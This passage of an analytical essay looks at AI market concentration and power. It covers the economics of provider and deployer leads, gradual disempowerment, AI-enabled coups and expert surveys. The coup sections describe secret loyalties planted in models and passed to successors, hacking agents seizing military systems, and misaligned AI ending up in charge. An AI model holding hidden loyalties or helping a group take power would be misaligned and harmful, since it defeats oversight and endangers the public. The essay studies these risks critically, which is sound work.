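| 0.9 | 1.5 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 1.0 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 1.1 | 3.1 to 1 | 6 to 1 | 106 to 1 |

The exponent a combines the effects of the separate links. If a lead of r in agents produces a revenue lead of r^b, and a revenue lead of R buys an agent lead of R^c, then a = b × c. Suppose better agents win customers more than proportionately (b = 1.3), but extra spending on agents has diminishing returns (c = 0.7). Then a is 0.91, and the weak second link makes the lead shrink even though the first is strong. If c rises to 0.9, a is 1.17 and the lead grows.

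The model is only an illustration. In reality a would change over time, and the model leaves out new competitors, regulators and luck.

Political influence matters mainly because it can change *a*. Suppose A persuades the government to make every insurer pay £10 million to certify its agents. That is 10% of annual revenue for an insurer with revenue of £100 million but 0.1% for one with £10 billion, so the rule protects A from small rivals even if its purpose is good. A government can also lower *a*, for example by making large insurers admit patients' agents.

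To estimate *a*, researchers could follow pairs of competitors from year to year. If leads of 2 to 1 typically shrank to 1.9 to 1 within a year, *a* would be about 0.93 per year. Measurement errors would make the estimate too low, because a lead overestimated one year tends to look smaller the next. Existing research instead examines single links, and most of it concerns the providers that build the models.

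### Why providers' leads might grow

Vipra and Korinek concluded in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve it more cheaply than two. Training a model is expensive, but each additional question costs little to answer. A $1 billion training run costs $10 per user for a provider with 100 million users and $100 per user for one with 10 million.

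User data could have a similar effect, because a model that improves with use attracts more use. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models this "data flywheel" and finds that a single ratio, the flywheel's intensity, determines whether several companies keep competing or one takes the whole market. This ratio plays much the same role as *a*. The result comes from a simulation and doesn't show how strong the flywheel is in practice.

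Legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman write in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that one or a few companies already control parts of the AI supply chain.

### Why they might shrink

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that training costs are small relative to operating costs and revenue. They compare a training cost of perhaps $1 billion for GPT-5 with roughly $5 billion for running OpenAI's models and expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. A market that size can support several companies that each pay for training.

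Goldstein and Salib argue mainly that followers can match a leader's advances cheaply. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million. That figure excludes the research that made the low cost possible, but Goldstein and Salib point out that others can now use the results. They also say that developers of open-weight models consistently offer models that would have been among the leading ones six months earlier.

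Goldstein and Salib give two reasons to expect this to continue. One is that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves about every eight months, by an estimate they cite from the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, matching a $1 billion model would still cost about $590 million after six months, and $125 million after two years. Falling costs alone don't explain how followers can stay only six months behind on small budgets.

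The other reason is that performance rises slowly with computing power. If performance is proportional to computing power raised to the power 0.1, for instance, doubling performance takes about 1,000 times as much computing power. A company with a tenth of the leader's computing power would still reach 79% of the leader's performance. This makes c small in the model.

They also argue that user data matters less than it did. Until late 2024, developers improved their models mostly by training them on more human-written text. Since then, much of the progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. This kind of progress depends more on how many good practice problems a company's engineers build than on how many people use its chatbot. Vipra and Korinek wrote before this change and before DeepSeek released V3.

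Prices also support Goldstein and Salib's case. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3 and $1.25 for GPT-5, its more capable successor. The lead has also passed between OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and possibly xAI, and ChatGPT's share of users has fallen. If being ahead helped a company get further ahead, the lead should have changed hands less often.

### What a six-month lag leaves out

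A company's lead can grow in capability even if it stays constant in months. If capability doubles every year, a company six months ahead has 1.4 times the capability of its follower. If progress speeds up so that capability doubles every two months, the same six-month lead means 8 times the capability. This is one reason automated AI research matters so much in the debate. A provider whose agents speed up its own research may pull ahead even while followers copy each model as quickly as before.

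Estimates of how long competitors take to match a leading model usually count from its public release. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, points out that companies already use some models without releasing them. If a provider uses a model internally for four months before release and competitors match it six months after release, the provider has had it for ten months by then.

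Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out the markets for chips, electricity and cloud computing, and what happens when one company owns several parts of the supply chain. Cheap models would not weaken a chip maker that sells to every model developer. Competition also does not guarantee that the developers themselves have little power. Goldstein and Salib describe one possible future in which AI companies have no monopoly and very thin profit margins but are still immensely powerful.

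### Evidence on deployers

An insurer can get ahead or fall behind even when AI providers compete fiercely. If every insurer can rent the same model at the same falling price, the model gives none of them a lasting lead, and their remaining advantages are the private records, staff and customers they already had.

In McKinsey's 2026 survey, the share of firms reporting an effect on profits stayed flat even though more large organisations were scaling agents. This suggests that the link between agents and revenue is still weak for most firms. But a firm that gained 1% counts the same as one that doubled its profits, so the share could stay flat while a few firms gained far more than the rest.

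A trading experiment in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) helps explain why an advantage may not last. Twelve groups of three agents traded a security whose true value was either 0 or 1. Agents earned more when their own model scored higher on a general capability index, but less when their group's average score was higher. In markets like this one, a firm would profit from a better agent only until its competitors upgraded theirs.

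Better agents don't necessarily make firms bigger either. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which a firm's preferred size depends on how well its members coordinate. If the firm's mix of members stays the same, making the AI systems more competent doesn't change that size. This fits the experiments in which large groups of agents gained more from good coordination than from extra copies. Better coordination might therefore concentrate a market more than more capable AI systems would.

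On balance, the evidence suggests that a has been below 1 for the leading providers' public models, though fast progress from automated research could change that. There is too little evidence to say whether a is below 1 for deployers.

### When institutions no longer need people

Beyond the familiar problem of concentrated markets, there are two arguments for how AI could permanently end most people's influence. One is that institutions could gradually stop responding to people without anyone planning it, and the other is that a small group could deliberately seize power.

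*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today. People steer these institutions explicitly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence because the institutions need them. A government that depends on workers' taxes has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, whatever its leaders think of them. In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and household spending accounts for about 70%.

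The argument has four main premises. First, AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost all work, including making decisions. Second, institutions serve people largely because they depend on people. Third, organizations that hold back from replacing people lose out to competitors, as when an insurer that keeps human claims handlers loses customers to one that doesn't. Fourth, the institutions weaken one another, because companies that profit from replacing people use some of the profit to influence politics and culture.

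If all four hold, wages shrink, households buy a smaller share of what the economy makes, and a government that taxes AI companies' profits has less reason to care what citizens want. This can happen without any agent disobeying or any person plotting. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control less and less of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. They consider human extinction a possible result.

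Workers replaced by earlier machines moved to other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this may not happen with AI, because those machines took over narrow tasks, whereas AI could also do the new jobs. They may be right, but their claim is about future systems, and much of the agent activity measured so far is in software.

The second premise is more doubtful. Governments already spend large sums on people who do no paid work, such as pensioners and those on disability benefits. Votes, families and a sense of fairness protect them, so usefulness to the economy cannot be the only reason institutions serve people. A defender could reply that pensioners once worked, that today's workers expect to become pensioners, and that nobody has seen whether votes and fairness would still protect people if almost everyone depended on support. Norway serves its citizens well despite its large oil revenues,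 but it still needs their work for everything else.

People might also keep control as owners and voters, taxing the AI companies and sharing out the money. Kulveit and colleagues expect owners to hand decisions to AI too, because AI systems work too fast and at too large a scale for people to supervise closely, and firms that insist on supervision fall behind. This argument is stronger the more supervision slows firms down or reduces their profits. If supervision cost each insurer 1% of its profit, a law could require it of all insurers, so none would lose out to another. Such a law would be much harder to sustain against foreign competitors or exemptions if supervision made insurers ten times slower.

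### When a small group no longer needs helpers

A dictator needs soldiers who will shoot and officials who will carry out orders, and any of them can refuse. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this need, because a few people who controlled enough capable systems could use them to do the work instead.

The argument holds only if AI systems can replace most of the soldiers, engineers and administrators a takeover requires, a small group can get control of those systems, and nobody else has systems able to stop the group. 80,000 Hours describes three ways to get control of military systems. A government could train the systems to obey its leader instead of the law. Someone at a provider could give a model a secret loyalty, which the model might pass on to later models it helps build. Or a group with much better hacking agents could break into the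 military's systems and disable them or take them over.

One good reason to doubt the argument is that militaries should be careful with such systems. 80,000 Hours accepts this and adds that mature democracies almost never have coups. But it replies that rivalry between countries may push militaries to move too fast, and that even strict testing may miss a secret loyalty. It also argues that a takeover may need only a small force, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest of the army stayed out. However, those battalions succeeded without AI, which weakens the claim that AI is essential.

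Controlling the world would also be much harder than taking over one government, because other countries would have their own agents and a strong reason to resist. The group would need either a very large technical lead or many years in power.

A comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who used AI systems to seize power would have to trust those systems to hand it over, at a moment when no one could control them. A coup that used badly aligned AI could therefore end with the AI in charge.

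Evidence for one of these arguments is weak evidence for the other. Falling wages, for example, would support the account of gradual disempowerment but do little to show that anyone could secretly control an army. The two problems also need different remedies. Inspecting models for hidden loyalties and tightening security inside AI companies, which 80,000 Hours considers fairly tractable, would make a coup harder. These measures would not help people whose work had lost its value. Sharing out AI companies' profits would, but it would hardly stop a group that controlled the weapons.

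### How 80,000 Hours joins the two

80,000 Hours is concerned with a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. It names three causes: AI-assisted seizures of power, wealth so large that its owners can bypass governments, and interference with people's ability to understand what is going on. Each makes the others easier. For example, a group that controls a government can enrich itself and shape the news, and rich people can pay for the influence needed for a takeover.

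Its case depends heavily on how many people large projects require. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. That many people have to be persuaded or paid, and some leak secrets or resign. If agents did most of the work, a few managers could carry out such projects without seeking the agreement of a large workforce.

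The timing is very uncertain. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but they didn't give the same odds for automating all human occupations until 2116. The two questions sound alike, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend a lot on wording.

80,000 Hours ranks concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems but calls its analysis exploratory. It notes that power is still widely spread, with no company earning even 1% of world GDP. It also says that automated research might stall, competition might give everyone good agents, and AI might make direct democracy easier. Most powerful people would themselves lose if someone else took all the power, so they have a reason to help prevent it. 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now instead of working on it directly, partly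 because badly planned efforts could backfire.

### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent survey of such risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons in between. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025.

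The experts considered 24 risks. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming no new safeguards and once assuming that companies and governments made practical, affordable efforts to reduce the risk.

Experts gave power centralisation an average probability of catastrophe of 18% without new safeguards (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) and 11% with them. It ranked fourth by average severity, at 3.47 out of 5, just behind three risks tied at 3.49. When all the experts could name three top concerns from the whole list, 23.5% chose power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

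The 18% covers more than the chance that someone will seize power by 2030, because the category also includes unfair distribution of benefits and growing inequality. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these are not equally bad. The experts may therefore have had different outcomes in mind, such as a dictatorship or a costly monopoly.

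The sample may also lean towards concern. Some participants nominated themselves, and each judged severity only in fields they claimed to know. Earlier research found that subject experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with strong track records do. The confidence interval reflects how much the experts' answers varied, so it cannot correct for a bias they share.

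Comparing the two scenarios is more informative, though the experts may have imagined different safeguards. They expected safeguards to cut the chance of catastrophe from a race between AI developers by more than half, from about 17% to 7%, but to cut the chance from power centralisation by only about two-fifths. One participant said that the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, so it would be hard to reverse centralisation with technical measures alone.

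### Concentration that people can still undo

Even a very concentrated market is far from a catastrophe. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that concentration is an unreliable measure of market power, because firms may have won more customers by being efficient. If a company has market power, a government can still break it up or regulate it.

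*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that a claim of permanent disempowerment has to show that people hand important decisions to AI, lose meaningful influence as a result, and then lose every realistic way of getting it back. Evidence for one step doesn't establish the next. For example, people who delegate decisions may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

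The size of a fleet of agents is a poor guide to how hard its owner's power would be to reverse. Suppose one insurer has 90% of the market, but patients can take their records elsewhere, courts can inspect its agents, and a rival could start within a year. Its power is large but reversible. Another has 40%, but no insurer still employs people who can assess a claim, and the regulator and the courts check its decisions using a model from the same provider that supplies its agents. The second situation could be much harder to reverse.

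People can also lose control in one place and keep it in another. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. Control comes in levels and is relative to a person or group. A patient who has no influence over how an insurer's agent reads a file may still be able to get the operation paid for, which is the goal that matters. The insurer's managers can also be fully in control while its patients are not. A statement that "humanity" keeps control of AI may therefore be true but of little use to most people.

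### When agents spread too widely

The forces that keep concentration low can create a different danger. If followers can cheaply copy the best models, so can fraudsters, and a government can inspect three large providers far more easily than a million people who run open-weight models at home. Goldstein and Salib, who argue that AI is not a natural monopoly, also wrote *How to Count AIs* with a third author, about how difficult it is to trace agents to anyone responsible.

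Arbel and colleagues think tracing each agent to an owner will not be enough. An owner who doesn't know what an agent is doing cannot stop it, and punishing the owner may not change how the agent acts. They also want "thick" identification, which would sort agents into stable units with consistent goals, because a penalty deters harm only if it falls on the group of agents that caused it. The law could then take money or computing power from the responsible unit.

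Suppose a million people run capable agents that no provider monitors, and one in 100,000 uses them for a serious attack each year. That makes ten attacks a year, most of which a society could probably survive and learn from. If a single provider ran all the agents, it might prevent nine of the ten. But if its managers had a 1% chance of abusing their position each year, the chance of this happening within 20 years would be about 18%. The choice between unmonitored agents and a single provider depends on how bad the worst of the ten attacks could be and whether anyone could remove managers who abused their position.

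Governments can partly avoid this choice. They can keep several providers in business and still require large deployers to register their fleets. They can also restrict the few capabilities that make mass attacks possible while leaving ordinary agents widely available. These measures work less well for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.
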